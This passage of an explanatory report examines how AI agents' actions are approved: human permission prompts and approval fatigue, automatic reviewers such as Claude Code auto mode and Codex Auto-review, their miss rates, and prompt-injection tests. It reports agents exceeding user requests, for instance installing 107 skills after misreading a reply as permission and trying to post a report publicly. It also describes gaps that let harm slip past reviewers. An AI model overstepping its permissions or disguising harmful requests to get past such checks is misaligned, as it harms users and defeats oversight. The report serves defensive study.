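Each user answers their own prompts, so a growing company doesn't build up a backlog as it would with a team reviewing a catalogue, but the number of wrong answers increases.

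A sandbox reduces prompts because the user only has to approve actions that go outside it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut the number of prompts by 84% in internal use. Somebody has to set up the sandbox and adjust it whenever the agent needs something new.

### How people respond

People ignored security prompts long before agents existed. Digital Applied's *Should Your AI Agent Ask First or Act First?* (2026) cites a 2013 study by Akhawe and Felt of 25.4 million browser warnings, in which users clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections. A 2012 study of Android by Felt and other colleagues found that only 17% of participants paid attention to an app's permissions while installing it.

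Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approved 93% of prompts, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These rates don't prove that users were careless, because most prompts concern harmless commands. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which can't get tired, approved 99% of the requests in the example above.

A better test is how often people stop a dangerous action. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the result when it was making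 automatic approval the default. Even so, real users would have to refuse such commands almost four times as often as the testers did to stop half of them.

Yan's participants did much better. They were 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who were asked to approve each action blocked 59.6% of the seven. The session was short, the descriptions were in plain language, and more than a third of the actions should have been refused, a far higher share than in ordinary work.

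Another group in the same study answered only ten prompts, because a model had already let eight harmless actions through. This group blocked 53.9% of the unwanted actions, so fewer prompts didn't make people more careful, at least in a session of about 11 minutes. A third group set rules in advance, such as "never" or "ask" for spending money. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules and then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions.

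Many people avoid approval prompts altogether. By June 2026, 5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a rule that allowed any command, and another 43% had rules nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Users also rely more on automatic approval as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. The share rises to over 40% with experience, according to a summary by CFA UK, a body for investment professionals. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so some of them have switched from approving each step to watching the work. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come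 from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep going rather than growing trust.

### Letting a model approve

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer whose decisions they could hardly see or control. Since then, Anthropic has made auto mode, its automatic reviewer, the usual default in Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default.

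Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it decides:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run without review. So do edits inside the project and actions that the user has allowed with a narrow rule.
2. Everything else goes to a classifier, a model that decides whether to block an action. It makes a quick first check and blocks anything doubtful.
3. If the first check objects, the classifier examines the same material again, this time reasoning about it.
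4. If it still objects, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the program asks the user.

In tests on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the first check wrongly blocked 8.5% of them, and the second reduced this to 0.4%. But the second check also let through more of the 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, raising the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

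OpenAI's Auto-review examines only requests to cross the sandbox boundary and some calls to MCP tools. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, whether an MCP call needs approval can depend on the tool's own labels, so the reviewer might never examine calls to a mislabelled tool.

| Automatic reviewer | Dangerous actions in the test | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode, March 2026 | 52 real actions that went too far | 17% |
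| Claude Code auto mode, March 2026 | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Claude Code auto mode, August 2026 | The commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Claude Code auto mode, August 2026 | Attacks designed by the safety company Apollo Research | 7%, down from 12% before improvements |
| Codex Auto-review, April 2026 | Synthetic actions that went too far | 9.7% |
| Codex Auto-review, April 2026 | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% |

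The companies used different tests, so the table can't show which reviewer is better. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. OpenAI's 0.7% miss rate covers only attacks that run external code, steal secrets or upload data. Including destructive deletions and data tampering raises it to 9.8%, although Trębacz and colleagues consider many of the extra misses minor.

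In the testers' study, auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and people blocked only six that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but points out that 11% of the commands still got through.

If one in 1,000 of the company's 36,000 daily prompts were dangerous, people who performed like the testers would stop about five of the 36 and approve 31. Auto mode would stop 32 and miss four. If it also wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless requests, it would raise 144 false alarms a day, and fewer than one in five of its refusals would be correct. The agent usually has to make only one more attempt after a false alarm, whereas in a catalogue a person would have to check each alarm.

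Anthropic also commissioned prompt injection tests from Trajectory Labs. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded when the same models ran without permission checks, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol show more clearly what a reviewer adds, since Auto-review cut successful attacks by about two-thirds, from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI released a new version shortly before Anthropic published these figures.

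Both companies' reviewers judge an action before anyone knows its effects. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested auto mode on tasks in which the user asks for a program to be run and the program secretly deletes or overwrites files. Harm occurred in 71.6% of these tasks with no approval and in 62.7% with auto mode. (The classifier was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so Anthropic's own setup might do better.) The researchers' system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and gives the reviewer a short report of what changed. If the reviewer refuses, Caper restores the earlier state. Caper cut harmful outcomes to 7.8% and blocked only 1% of otherwise identical tasks with a harmless program. It works only for commands whose effects stay inside the copy, so it can't undo sending an e-mail.

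### When every step looks harmless

Approval works fairly well against a risky combination of actions if the last step looks wrong. In the mail example, the user asked for a summary, but the agent tries to send password-reset messages to an address the user never mentioned. An approver who knows the request and reads the call can notice the mismatch without knowing the agent's earlier steps.

A harmful combination of actions is much harder for the user to catch when the last step is one they wanted. Suppose the user asks for a weekly update on a public project page, and a stranger's text leads the agent to include figures from a private file. The agent can read the file without approval, and the user expects it to post the update. The approval prompt shows the text of the update but not where the figures came from.

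An automatic reviewer could trace the figures if it read everything the agent had read, but then it would also read the stranger's text. Anthropic withholds tool results from its classifier so that planted instructions can't influence it, and accepts that the classifier sometimes can't tell where a detail came from. OpenAI's reviewer receives relevant tool results, which helps it trace data but exposes it to planted text.

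Reviewers can handle some sequences of actions. Auto mode treats several commands joined together as one action, and if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the script. When one agent hands work to another, auto mode checks the request first, because the second agent would treat it as the user's instruction. A long sequence also gives a reviewer more chances to catch harm. In one of OpenAI's tests, Auto-review flagged at least one action in 96.1% of the harmful sequences. But the extra chances help only if some step looks suspicious. Wu and colleagues left open how well Caper would handle harm spread over several steps that each look benign.

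The agent can also mistake a remark for approval. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes a case in which an agent recommended a collection of skills and the user replied with a word that meant "go on". The agent took this as permission and installed 107 skills, although the user had decided against them six hours earlier. This resembles the authorization confusion that Xie and colleagues measured. The program that runs the agent should record approvals itself, so that they don't depend on how the model interprets a conversation.

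### Approving calls, plans or boundary crossings

The user can approve a whole plan, or only the calls that fail a label check, instead of approving each call. If the user asks the agent to answer messages from ten suppliers, and the agent reads and answers them one at a time, it makes 20 calls.

| What needs approval | Prompts | What the user can judge | What may get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every call | 20 | The exact text and recipient | Harm that depends on earlier steps |
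| The plan | 1 | The order and purpose of the steps | Details filled in later, or steps outside the plan |
| Calls that fail a label check, ordinary agent | 9 | The blocked reply and the origin of its text | Mistakes that break no rule |
| Calls that fail a label check, mail hidden from the planning model | 0 | Nothing, since no call is blocked | Mistakes that break no rule |

The ordinary agent can send the first reply without approval, because it has read only that supplier's message. From the second reply on, its context contains text that the recipient isn't allowed to read, so the gate requires approval each time. If the agent hides the mail from its planning model and drafts each reply separately, every reply contains only text its recipient may read.

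A plan shows the user a sequence of actions, which prompts for single actions don't. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests, which suggests they read plans more closely. But they may reject many plans for being poor solutions, so the figure doesn't show how often they would spot a dangerous step. Planted text often arrives after the plan is made, so approving the plan protects the user only if the program holds the agent to it, as CaMeL does, and checks the details the agent fills in later.

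Label checks avoid the most approval prompts on tasks that don't depend on what strangers have written. On simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, Kolluri and colleagues found that an agent that asked before every consequential action needed an average of one to nearly four approvals per task, while Prudentia needed none. A prompt can also include the labels, which an attacker can't change, to show the user which data came from outside. Each approval should cover only one call, as in Kravchenko and colleagues' system, so that permission to send one reply doesn't extend to the next. But an agent that misunderstands the user and deletes the wrong file may not break any label rule, so Kolluri and colleagues see labels as a replacement only for approvals that guard against attacks.

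### How far to rely on approval

The best argument for approving actions while the agent runs is that the approver can know what the user asked for, which file the agent is about to send and who would receive it, whichever catalogue the tools came from. Wu and colleagues describe a standard command that removes temporary files in one project and the source code in another. No catalogue review could approve or reject that command for everyone. In a case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this, although both the request and the site were legitimate.

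The evidence against relying on approval is just as strong. People in the largest test missed 86% of dangerous commands, and automatic reviewers still miss up to 17%. In the example company, auto mode would miss four dangerous requests a day, or about 1,000 in a working year. Auto-review never examines what an agent does inside its sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look benign.

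Both companies therefore treat approval as an addition to fixed limits. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic argues for hard limits on an agent's files, network and execution environment. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. OpenAI advises operators who get too many routine approval requests to adjust the sandbox before loosening the reviewer's rules.

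A company that depends on human approval should measure how often its staff catch dangerous actions, because careful and careless users could both have a 97% approval rate. It could occasionally insert a harmless test prompt that looks dangerous, as Anthropic did with its testers, and count the refusals.
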